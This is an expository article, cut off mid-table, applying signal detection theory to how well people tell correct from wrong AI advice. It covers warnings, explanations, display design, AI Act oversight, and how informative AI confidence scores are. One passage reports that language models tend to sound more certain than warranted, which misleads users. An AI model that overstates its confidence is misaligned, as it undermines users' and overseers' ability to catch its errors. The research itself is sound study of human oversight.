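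Since more than half of the advice was wrong and the scoring penalised both kinds of mistake equally, the best criterion was about +0.1. The participants accepted advice too readily, so they judged only 66% of the recommendations correctly, when a person with their sensitivity could have reached 69%. The same habit would do more harm in a real clinic, where accepting a wrong diagnosis may be far more harmful than questioning a correct one.

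People did much better in a trivia tournament. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced players who competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On questions that allowed discussion, the players gave a first answer, saw two agents' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 81%. An agent picked at random was right 59% of the time.

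Trivia teams adopted 94% of correct AI answers and rejected 88% of misleading ones. If the two percentages cover comparable cases, d' is roughly 2.8. People may be unusually good at judging trivia answers, because a player who cannot recall a name may still recognise it on the screen. Seeing the word "melanoma" does not help a dermatologist recognise one in the same way. The players could also discuss the answers and compare two agents, which may have helped them.

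The players' discernment depended on their own knowledge. In about half of the cases, they had no answer or were not confident in the one they had. They adopted an AI answer in 96% of these cases, although the AI was right in only 73%, so they must have accepted at least 86% of the wrong advice. This was sensible because a wrong answer scored no worse than a blank one.

Comparing the agents could also mislead the players. When one of the two agents repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the correct alternative about 60% of the time. Gor and colleagues found that some strong teams accepted too little of the agents' advice and some weak teams accepted too much, while teams of average skill struck the best balance.

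Researchers who study language models also have to decide what counts as wrong advice. Berger and colleagues used a dataset of headlines fact-checked by ChatGPT 3.5, which was often unsure about true headlines. They followed the original study in counting "unsure" as incorrect. Going by the published percentages, about 13 of the 19 pieces of advice counted as wrong were "unsure" answers, and a reader who sticks to their own view after such an answer has not detected an error.

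### Too much and too little

The next table compares people's actual criterion with the best one for their sensitivity, assuming both mistakes are equally bad. All values are calculated from published rates, except the d' and c from Pearson and colleagues.

| Study | Advice counted | Share of that advice that was correct | d' | Actual c | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | All | 77% | 0.79 | −0.52 | −1.5 |
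| Pearson and colleagues | All | 50% | 0.87 | −0.32 | 0 |
| Choudhury and colleagues | All | 48% | 0.98 | −0.49 | +0.1 |
| Berger and colleagues | Disagreements | 62% | 0.43 | +0.63 | −1.1 |
| *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* | Disagreements | 87–90% | 1.45–1.83 | −0.28 to −0.23 | −1.5 to −1.0 |

In the three rows that count all the advice, people's criterion hardly varies, although the best criterion varies a great deal. People were moderately ready to accept advice whether the AI was right half of the time or three quarters of the time. They were therefore too ready to accept advice from a poor AI and not ready enough to accept it from a good one, just as people adjust their criterion too little with simpler decision aids. Three studies with different tasks and participants cannot establish this firmly, and people in the experiments with a 50% error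 rate may have assumed that nobody would give them such a bad AI.

The two rows on disagreements probably differ for several reasons. The ear clinicians had a better AI and a difficult task, so they had more reason to defer. They also saw the AI's diagnosis long after giving their own, whereas many people in the ten datasets had just committed to an answer and would have had to reverse it. An experiment could separate these causes by showing one group the AI's advice after they answer, showing a second group advice from the same AI before they answer, and giving a third group no advice.

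## What improves discrimination, and what only changes the readiness to accept?

Organisations use warnings, explanations, training and redesigned screens to help people use advice well. Any of these can change how well a person tells good advice from bad (discrimination), how readily they accept advice (the criterion), both or neither. Moving the criterion helps only people who were accepting too much or too little advice, and it can make other people's decisions worse. Better discrimination helps however readily a person accepts advice.

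Suppose an intervention makes correct advice seem more believable by an amount a and wrong advice by an amount b, both in standard deviations, while the person's threshold stays where it was. The z-values of the two acceptance rates then rise by a and b, so

change in d' = a − b

change in c = −½ (a + b)

A general warning applies to all advice, so a and b should be about equal and only the criterion should move. To improve discrimination, an intervention has to supply information that differs between correct and wrong advice, or help the person use such information. The table applies three invented interventions, including the earlier warning, to Ana's use of the AI that is right 80% of the time.

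| Intervention | a | b | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | −0.64 | 82% |
| General warning | −0.5 | −0.5 | 78% | 31% | 1.28 | −0.14 | 76% |
| Persuasive explanation | +0.5 | +0.5 | 96% | 69% | 1.28 | −1.14 | 83% |
| Explanation that exposes errors | +0.25 | −0.5 | 94% | 31% | 2.03 | −0.52 | 89% |

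The persuasive explanation makes Ana accept more wrong advice, but it still improves her accuracy slightly because she had been too reluctant to accept advice. If accepting wrong advice were ten times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the warning would be much better for her than the persuasive explanation.

### Telling people to be sceptical

In *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), Peters and Scharlau tested an instruction to be sceptical in four experiments with 131 people. Participants sorted 216 images. Some assigned geometric shapes to two unfamiliar categories, and others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real or computer-generated. They did this first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that the researchers had made up. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, then worsened in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%.

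One group read that the AI was very good but might still make some errors, and that they should use its answers. The other group also read that human intuition is a useful guide to the AI's errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The sceptical instruction did not help. With advice, d' for sorting the images rose by 0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the other, a difference too small to mean much. While the AI was performing worst, the sceptical group did about as well as the other group (a d' of 1.4 against 1.3). The clearest difference was the sceptical group's slightly smaller gain from correct advice. Results favoured the sceptical instruction in only one of the four experiments.

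Those values measure how well people sorted images with the AI's help. The counts that Peters and Scharlau publish also allow a calculation for the advice itself, over all cases:

| Group | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical instruction | 85.1% | 44.2% | 1.19 | −0.45 |
| Neutral instruction | 85.9% | 46.0% | 1.17 | −0.49 |

The instruction hardly shifted even the criterion, which a warning should shift most easily. People may have stopped thinking about the instruction, which they read only once, before seeing 216 images. Peters and Scharlau mention a 2024 study by Bo and colleagues in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. They also mention a study by Metzger and colleagues in which a disclaimer shown only beforehand did not change people's attitudes to a language model's output.

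Exposure to bad advice did not sharpen people's judgement either. A person can notice that an AI is making more mistakes without knowing which answers are wrong. Participants' reported trust fell and their distrust rose, which shows that they noticed the decline. Neither measure recovered when the advice improved. Yet participants sorted the images equally well before and after the bad phase, with a d' of 2.0 both times.

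Reported trust in these experiments seems to measure the criterion more than discrimination. People who trusted the AI more gained more from its correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from its wrong advice (−0.39). If an organisation raises or lowers trust, acceptance of correct and wrong advice should therefore rise or fall together, although a correlation across people does not prove that changing one person's trust would have this effect.

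The delay between the two sessions may have mattered more than the instruction. When the advice contradicted a participant's earlier answer, participants adopted it 74% of the time if it was correct and 35% if it was wrong, which gives a c of −0.13. (One table in the paper prints these rates under reversed headings, but only this reading fits the other totals.) In the pooled data of Berger and colleagues, c was +0.63. The difference fits the earlier suggestion about the ear clinicians, that people give up an answer more easily if they have not just committed to it. However, some participants would have changed their answers in the second session without any advice, and the tasks differed.

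Warnings can work better than this one did. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that such a warning reduces how much people adopt an AI's bias. This is a benefit whether the warning improves discrimination or makes the criterion stricter, but a stricter criterion would also lead people to reject more of the AI's sound advice.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against the bias can overcorrect, so that people discount AI output too heavily. Because the Act names only over-reliance, providers may have an incentive to build systems that encourage too much rejection. The paper acknowledges that lawmakers may have intended this, accepting some human error to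 keep decisions in human hands. In signal detection terms, they would then have judged accepting wrong advice to be worse than rejecting correct advice, which would call for a stricter criterion.

### Making the aid more reliable

People change their criterion when the aid improves. In *Effects of trust and perceived self-efficacy on aided judgement*, Zijlstra and Payne (2025) gave people a fictional text-editing aid for questions about spelling and grammar. They defined bias as the tendency to accept the aid's advice. Bias differed significantly between groups whose aids differed in reliability. It also varied with how much people had trusted similar systems before the task, but not with their belief in their own ability.

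The study grew out of a doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *Automated Assistance and Perceptions of Trust and Confidence*, which reports five related experiments. Participants chose the better of two similar sentences or judged whether a single sentence was correct. Those with a more reliable aid accepted more of its advice, even though nobody told them how reliable it was. They presumably judged its reliability from the suggestions they could check themselves, and grammar is easier to check than a forecast.

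Accepting more advice from a better aid is sensible, but the thesis found that people still underused a highly reliable one. As in the dot experiments, their criterion moved in the right direction but not far enough. The thesis shows that people can adjust to an aid's quality, at least when they know the subject well enough to notice it, even though the criterion hardly varied with the AI's accuracy in the comparison between studies of AI advice.

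*Automated decision aids* likewise found that, in an air traffic control task, an aid that was 75% reliable influenced people's choices less than one that was 95% reliable. When people gave the right answer despite wrong advice, they took longer than on matched decisions without an aid. Rejecting wrong advice may therefore take extra time. If so, a busy operator would accept more wrong advice without becoming less able to recognise it.

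### Giving a recommendation or only the evidence

A designer can also leave out the recommendation and give people only material to help them decide for themselves. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches with 290 people in Britain. Participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words, some of them misleading. The AI's outputs came from GPT-4 and were selected so that the AI was right 70% of the time.

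The researchers assigned participants to five conditions. One group had no AI, and another saw only a recommendation. A third saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and a fourth saw a recommendation and could explore other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but received no recommendation.

The groups differed significantly in the criterion, c, but not in accuracy or d'. Compared with the group without AI, c was lower by 0.19 with a bare recommendation, by 0.34 with an explanation added and by 0.21 with exploration added. In the group that had AI but no recommendation, c was only 0.09 lower, which was not significant. That group also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group with the bare recommendation.

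These measures describe judgements about the theme, with "present" as the positive answer. A lower c therefore means that people became readier to answer "present", not that they became readier to accept the AI's advice, which could also be "absent".

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because accuracy alone would not reveal it, and they argue that designers should preserve people's own standards of evidence. But the baseline value of c in their model was +1.16, a strong reluctance to report a theme, and the recommendations only made people less reluctant, moving them towards neutral. Whether this shift is harmful depends on how common themes are and how bad each kind of mistake is. In the forensic work that inspired the task, where saying "present" could mean naming an innocent suspect, the original reluctance might well be preferable.

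People may not have lowered their standards, because occasionally copying the AI has the same effect. Suppose a person has a d' of 1 and a c of +1.16, and so reports 25% of the real themes and 5% of the false ones. They then copy the AI on a random fifth of the puzzles and judge the rest as before. If the AI is right on 70% of both kinds of puzzle, they report 34% of the real themes and 10% of the false ones. Their c falls by 0.31, to +0.85, and their d' falls only from 1 to 0.89. Copying on a tenth of the puzzles would lower c by 0.17. Occasional copying could therefore explain nearly the whole range of shifts that Benk and Miller observed.

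The experiment was also too short to rule out effects on sensitivity. Each person judged ten puzzles with feedback in training and ten without it in the test. If five of the ten contained the theme, one extra "present" response to those five could change that person's c by 0.25. Averages over nearly 60 people per group vary less, and the standard error of each shift in c was 0.06. But c is half the sum of two z-values, while d' is their difference, so the error in d' would be about twice as large if the two rates vary independently. A change in d' of 0.2 could easily have gone undetected.

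Every group had a higher d' in the test phase than in training, and the group without a recommendation improved the most. This is mild evidence that practice with feedback improves discrimination, and that people learn more when they have to work out the answer. Participants who knew more about the task also had a higher d', but knowledge had no effect on c. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as open to the shift as novices. But their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, and a forensic examiner with formal standards of evidence might respond differently.

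### Explanations and displays that make checking easier

Many designers hope that explanations will reveal when the AI is wrong. Berger and colleagues compared their tie-breaker with explained AI advice in 16 conditions. The tie-breaker was more accurate in 11 and less accurate in three, which all used the hotel reviews. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with unexplained advice. These accuracy comparisons do not show whether the explanations changed d' or c.

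The dermatologists' result is less surprising given how an explanation affects a and b. An AI that has mistaken a harmless mole for a melanoma can highlight the part of the image that led to the error, which may look suspicious to the doctor too. The explanation then makes both wrong and correct advice more believable. It improves discrimination only if it lets the person check something they could not easily check before, as when an AI that solves a maze draws its path.

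Braun, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue*, tested a display with that purpose. They asked 187 people, mostly students, to mark errors in details, such as addresses and past jobs, that an AI had extracted from five fictional CVs. For some participants, the screen coloured each detail's source in the CV, connected it to the extracted text with a line, and showed how certain the AI was. These participants found 93.2% of the errors, compared with 88.1% for those without these features.

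The links probably helped people discriminate, because they made the original text easier to find, and comparing two short pieces of text shows whether a detail is correct. But the score counted only the errors found, so greater suspicion could also have produced the gain. Participants with the links accepted 6.8% of the wrong details, compared with 11.9% without them. If they also accepted 96% of the correct details instead of 98%, d' would be about 3.2 with or without the links. Part of the gain may also have come from the displayed certainty, which was low only for wrong details, so any low value marked an error.

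Braun and colleagues also varied the AI's accuracy. People found 93.8% of the errors when the AI was right 60% of the time and 87.7% when it was right 90% of the time. The researchers attribute the decline to automation bias and to the difficulty of spotting a few errors among many similar items. A sensible change in criterion would also lower the detection rate. For a checker with a d' of 3.2 who considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, the best response to the more accurate AI is to lower the threshold for accepting a detail by about 0.56, which would raise the share of errors accepted from 6% to about 16%. Participants' share rose to 12%. Fewer mistakes remained in the records with the more accurate AI, about 0.6 per person compared with 1.2, because it made 5 errors in 50 details instead of 20.

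Presenting the details in batches of four to six seemed to help people who had the more accurate AI. Those who worked through batches found 90.6% of the errors, while those who saw everything at once found 84.4%. Batches did not help people who had the less accurate AI, and they made no significant difference overall.

A later paper by four of the same researchers, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, reports two online experiments on checking extracted information. The first varied what people learned before the task and the second varied the display during it, and both significantly affected how well people detected errors. The experiments are good evidence that presentation matters when the checker has the source at hand, but they provide little evidence about tasks such as diagnosis or forecasting, where no display can place the right answer next to the AI's.

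*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in language models that check other AI systems' work. A longer account of the steps an AI claimed to have taken made some models reject more correct recommendations, while all of them still caught nearly every error. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced the wrongful rejections, and error detection stayed near its maximum, so the labels evidently improved discrimination. People may not respond in the same way, but here too the useful addition was a link to the evidence.

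### Oversight as the detection of errors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker base a general account of oversight on the distinction between an overseer's sensitivity and response bias. They argue that people can reduce the risks of an AI system only if they reliably detect its errors, which they take to include unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They divide the influences on both sensitivity and response bias into features of the task, the system and the person.

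Experiments on accuracy have tested features of the task, the system and the person. The share of errors in the task affects how many of them people catch, probably in large part by changing the criterion. Links to the source, a feature of the system, probably improve sensitivity, while the aid's reliability changes the criterion. In Benk and Miller's data, a person's task knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the criterion, though this was sensitivity in judging the puzzles, not the advice.

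Unfair outputs are harder to fit into the theory because somebody first has to choose a standard of fairness, as Langer and colleagues point out. An extracted address either matches the CV or does not. But suppose a hiring system recommends 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The result is unfair if the standard requires equal recommendation rates for both groups. If the standard requires equal treatment of equally qualified applicants, whether the result is unfair depends on their qualifications, so the same output can be a signal under one standard and noise under the other.

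An overseer can score badly even when they apply their own standard without error. Suppose an organisation and an overseer use different standards of fairness, which agree on 80% of the cases the organisation considers unfair and 80% of those it considers fair. Measured by the organisation's standard, the overseer accepts 80% of the fair outputs and 20% of the unfair ones, which gives a d' of 1.68. Agreeing on a standard would raise d', but paying closer attention would not.

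Unfairness can also be invisible in a single case. A rejected applicant's file may contain good grounds for rejection, and the overseer would notice the problem only by seeing that the system had recommended similar applicants of another nationality. A screen that shows one applicant at a time doesn't provide this comparison, so d' will be close to zero for such cases, however conscientious the overseer is. Showing comparable applicants side by side might help, as the links to the CV did.

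A large experiment suggests that ordinary human oversight does not remove unfair discrimination by an AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, reports that human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. Equal agreement rates would be weak evidence on their own, because two systems may make the same recommendation for most applicants. The stronger evidence is that the AI's discrimination affected the decisions despite the professionals' oversight.

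This result could reflect low sensitivity, a liberal criterion or both. In interviews and workshops accompanying the experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Some overseers may therefore recognise an unfair recommendation and accept it anyway. Different instructions from their employer might change that, but training them to recognise unfairness would not.

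In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that Article 14 of the AI Act makes overseers responsible for detecting discriminatory outcomes as well as errors. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe how hard it is to check whether overseers can do this. Checklists are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments in all the settings where people oversee AI would take a great deal of time and money. A checklist can confirm that a provider has displayed a warning or supplied an explanation, but neither is reliable evidence that the overseer can tell a wrong output from a correct one.

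## How much can an AI's stated confidence help?

An AI system can help people catch its mistakes by indicating which answers are likely to be wrong. Many systems attach a confidence score to each answer, and language models can express doubt in words. These signals help a person tell correct advice from wrong advice only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right.

Signal detection theory can also measure how reliably an AI gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which is called metacognitive sensitivity. The term comes from research on people, and applying it to an AI does not imply that the AI is self-aware. The signal is again whether the AI's answer is correct, but the evidence is now the AI's own confidence. Psychologists call the original judgement ("is there a weapon in the bag?") type 1 and the judgement about that judgement ("is my answer right?")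 type 2.

The most common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, and their means are d' standard deviations apart, then AUC = Φ(d'/√2).

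### Why calibration is not enough

An AI is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The table compares three invented AIs that each give 100 answers, 80 of them right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUC | Errors found by checking the 50 least confident answers |
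|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 10 of 20, on average |
| 96% on 50 answers (48 right), 64% on the other 50 (32 right) | 0 | 0.75 | 18 of 20 |
| 100% on the 80 right answers, 99% on the 20 wrong ones | 0.20 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |

The first AI is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same score, so its scores do not help a reviewer decide which answers to check. The third AI follows an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). Its scores identify every error, but a user who took "99%" literally would accept all the errors. Someone who noticed the pattern could fix this by relabelling the scores, but relabelling could not improve the first AI's scores.

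### Separating confidence from skill

The AUC depends on how good the AI is at the task as well as on how well it uses its evidence to set its confidence. On a two-choice task, an ideal detector, which uses all its evidence, can reach an AUC of only about 0.63 if it is right 66% of the time. An ideal detector that is right 93% of the time can reach about 0.90 because it has better evidence.

Meta-d' corrects for this difference. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need on the original task to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d' gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the ratings reflect all the available evidence and below 1 when they reflect only part of it.

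Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three two-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected much of the available evidence but not all of it. M-ratio and AUC sometimes ranked results differently. Mistral's ratings on the speech task had a higher M-ratio than DeepSeek's on a sentiment task, but a lower AUC because Mistral was less sensitive to the difference between speech and writing.

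The M-ratio can help a developer judge whether a model's confidence could be better. The AUC is more relevant to a user because it measures how well the confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of why they do.

Meta-d' requires a task with two possible answers, so it does not suit most questions that people ask a chatbot. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) explains that applying it to open questions pushes the M-ratio close to 1 regardless of how the model behaves. He instead measured how much knowing a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right. For four small open models on trivia questions, the reduction ranged from 15% to 30%. The most accurate model, Gemma 2, had the least informative confidence. An earlier version of the paper reported that confidence became steadily less informative as accuracy rose,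 but Cacioli withdrew that claim after finding that his automatic scoring had marked many right answers wrong.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a simpler measure, type 2 d'. A model answers a question and also outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it knows the answer. Type 2 d' is the z-value of its "yes" rate when its answers were right minus the z-value of its "yes" rate when they were wrong.

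### When a less accurate AI is more useful

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, model what a person can gain from an AI's confidence. (Chen and colleagues have an unrelated paper with a similar title.) In the model, the person has their own answer and sees the AI's answer and confidence. They follow the AI when its answer is more likely to be right than theirs, and otherwise keep their own.

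In the model, the AI's confidence scores, converted to log odds, form two bell curves with equal spread, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. The person knows how likely their own answer is to be right and how likely the AI is to be right at each level of confidence. In the simplest version, the person is equally sure of every answer, and their accuracy does not depend on whether the AI is right.

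With h for the person's accuracy and p for the AI's, the best threshold on the AI's confidence is

best c = [ln(h / (1 − h)) − ln(p / (1 − p))] / d'

This is the earlier rule for disagreements on a two-choice task, with the AI's confidence as the evidence. The threshold determines the two acceptance rates, Φ(d'/2 − c) for correct advice and Φ(−d'/2 − c) for wrong advice. In the notation used here, the formula for joint accuracy is then

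joint accuracy = p × correct-acceptance rate + h × [p × (1 − correct-acceptance rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − wrong-acceptance rate)]

The first term covers cases where the person follows the AI and the AI is right. The second covers cases where they keep their own answer, which is right with probability h.

Suppose the person is right 55% of the time and the AI 66%, and the AI's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.89 (a d' of 1.73). The best criterion, c, is −0.27, at which the person accepts 87% of correct advice and 27% of wrong advice. Joint accuracy is then 76%. If the AI's confidence were uninformative, the person could do no better than copy every answer and be right 66% of the time.

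A less accurate AI can therefore lead to better decisions if its confidence is informative enough. With perfectly informative confidence, joint accuracy would be p + (1 − p) × h. This person would reach a joint accuracy of 80% with such an AI that was right 55% of the time, which is better than with an AI that was right 75% of the time but had uninformative confidence.

The advantage of informative confidence depends on the person having a reasonable answer to fall back on. If they are almost never right, they should always follow the AI, so the more accurate AI is better regardless of how informative its confidence is.

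### Testing the model

Li and Steyvers tested these predictions with 110 people. Participants watched a three-second animation of dots in four colours, chose the most common colour and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence from 0 to 100, could revise their answer, and learned whether they had been right. Each person completed 100 trials with one of five simulated AIs. The last column is calculated from the formula above, using each group's accuracy before advice.

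| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

More informative confidence led to better decisions. People with the 55%-accurate AI also did significantly better than those with the three 66%-accurate AIs whose confidence was less informative. The group with the 55%-accurate AI had started with slightly higher accuracy than most of the other groups, but the analysis controlled for whether each first answer was right.

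Participants evidently used the scores. With the best AI, they gained 12 points over copying its answers, out of about 16 possible under the formula. In the earlier dot experiments, by contrast, strength ratings from a 93%-accurate aid made no measurable difference. The scores may have been harder to ignore here because at least a third of the AI's answers were wrong, and an AUC of 0.99 made the pattern easy to learn.

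Someone who knew which of their answers were more likely to be wrong could do better than the formula's result, because the formula treats people as equally sure of all their answers. But people may not know this well. In the face-judging study by Pearson and colleagues, meta-d' for participants' confidence in their own answers was only 0.09 with human guidance and 0.13 with AI guidance.

It is less clear how often a less accurate AI would be the better choice in practice. On a two-choice task, an AI that was right 55% of the time could hardly have an AUC of 0.99, because if its confidence showed that an answer was probably wrong, it could give the other one. With four colours, an AI can have good evidence that its answer is wrong without knowing which of the other three is right. Even so, Li and Steyvers constructed their AIs' confidence scores to have the desired AUC. When they examined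 102 variants of real language models on a reading task, accuracy and AUC had a correlation of 0.84. The more accurate model usually had the more informative confidence as well, though there were exceptions, including three Llama models with low accuracy and a high AUC.

### What users infer from a language model's answer

Chatbot users usually see no confidence score, so they have to judge from the text, which may carry much less information than the model's internal probabilities. To measure this gap, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4o on trivia. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to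 possible answers.

| Model | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If both sets of scores form bell curves with equal spread, the models' internal confidence had a d' of about 0.9 to 1.1. People's estimates had a d' of 0.3 to 0.4, about a third of the sensitivity that the models' internal confidence would have allowed. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The gap could differ in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and all three models are now old.

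In a second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People's confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but did not improve what signal detection theory calls discrimination, here the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

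The wording in that experiment did not depend on the model's internal confidence. To estimate the effect of wording that did, the researchers kept only the trials in which the two happened to match. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and had a higher AUC. This may understate the benefit, since the same participants had read many expressions of doubt that were unrelated to the model's confidence.

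A model could also state its confidence directly. Steyvers and Peters (2025) report in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that studies consistently find stated confidence separates right from wrong answers less well than confidence calculated from the model's internal probabilities. One reason may be that models use so few values when they state their confidence. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Dai in which over 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

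Steyvers and Peters also report that language models are reluctant to express uncertainty, possibly because their training rewards answers people prefer, and people prefer answers that sound certain. Confident wording can mislead people because they respond to it whether or not it is justified. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that users' trust often rises with an AI's confidence even when the AI is inaccurate.

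### Knowing that an answer is doubtful

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants could better judge whether the AI was right when its wording matched its confidence, but their own answers did not become more accurate. They gave these answers on the multiple-choice questions, after seeing the model's. They agreed with it 82% of the time, and 51% of their answers were correct, against 52% of GPT-3.5's.

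Li and Steyvers's formula suggests why. In earlier research, people without specialist knowledge answered similar questions correctly about 35% of the time. If participants had been equally accurate and had used GPT-3.5's internal confidence perfectly, joint accuracy would have been about 55%, only 3 percentage points above the model's own. They could recognise a doubtful answer but rarely had a better one to replace it with.

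Such users would benefit more from looking the answer up, so an AI should express doubt in a way that encourages them to do so. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who answered eight difficult medical questions. Participants saw answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could search the web or follow links. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each uncertain word.

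None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each reasoning step made them search the web and follow links less, without increasing agreement. People may have treated these scores as a check already done for them. Single scores and step-by-step scores also lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

The experiment does not show that people would ignore good information about uncertainty. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical displays, not ones selected for quality, and they note that current methods are still often overconfident when the answer is wrong. The uncertainty scores for the word shading came from the model's internal probabilities, while the other two displays used its stated confidence. A further test could give people scores with a known, high AUC, as Li and Steyvers did,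 and measure whether people look up the doubtful answers more often than the sound ones.

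## How is sensitivity to bad advice measured, and when do the measures mislead?

Estimates of d' and c depend on how researchers design the study and on assumptions about how people decide. When an assumption fails, a change in a person's readiness to accept advice can look like a change in their ability to tell good advice from bad, or the reverse.

### Designing the study

The experiments in which Peters and Scharlau tested a sceptical instruction are a useful example. They calculated d' for the images themselves (such as real and computer-generated faces), separately for trials with correct and with wrong advice. The averages were 2.46 and 0.28. Those two numbers also reveal how well people judged the advice, because someone who classifies an image correctly must have accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Averaged over the AI's two verdicts,

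d' for the advice = (2.46 + 0.28) / 2 = 1.37

c for the advice = −(2.46 − 0.28) / 4 = −0.55

Researchers also need to know which advice is correct. Peters and Scharlau knew this because their shapes followed a fixed rule and their pictures had a known origin. Medical diagnoses are rarely so certain, and a few mistakes in the answer key can greatly distort the measures when wrong advice is rare. Suppose Ana, the invented user who accepts 90% of correct advice and 50% of wrong advice, has an AI that is right 90% of the time, and the key is wrong in a random 5% of cases. Nearly a third of the advice marked "wrong" is then correct. Ana's measured wrong-acceptance rate rises to 63%, and her d' drops from 1.28 to 0.94, although her behaviour is the same.

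Researchers also choose whether people answer before they see the advice. Guo and colleagues assume that they do, because people who have already answered cannot simply adopt the AI's answer without forming their own view, and because researchers can then compare the final decisions with the best possible combination of the two answers. However, the earlier comparison of studies suggested that people may defend an answer they have just given. The evidence on how much the order matters is mixed. Guo and colleagues describe an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting rearrest, in which people who answered first were about as accurate as people who saw the AI's prediction immediately.

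Researchers must also decide how to treat people who decline to judge. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), participants said whether a teammate was an AI, a human or "not sure", and the calculation of d' left out the "not sure" answers. Leaving them out is reasonable, but it can raise d'. For example, if a person with a d' of 1 and a neutral threshold says "not sure" whenever the evidence is within half a standard deviation of the midpoint, they decline to judge about a third of the cases and have a d' of 1.4 on the rest. Two groups can therefore differ in d' only because one says "not sure" more readily.

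### Two wrong answers in twenty trials

An AI that is right 90% of the time gives, on average, two wrong answers in 20 trials. With exactly two, the share of wrong answers a participant accepts can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Half of the time, a participant whose true rate is 50% will accept both or neither. In those cases, d' cannot be calculated, because the z-values of 0% and 100% are infinite.

*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compares two standard corrections for rates of 0 or 1. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to both the number of acceptances and the number of rejections, for correct and wrong advice alike. The 1/(2N) rule changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate the rate. The table shows what each rule does if Ana accepts 16 of the 18 correct answers.

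| Wrong answers accepted | Chance of this result | d' (log-linear) | c (log-linear) | d' (1/(2N)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
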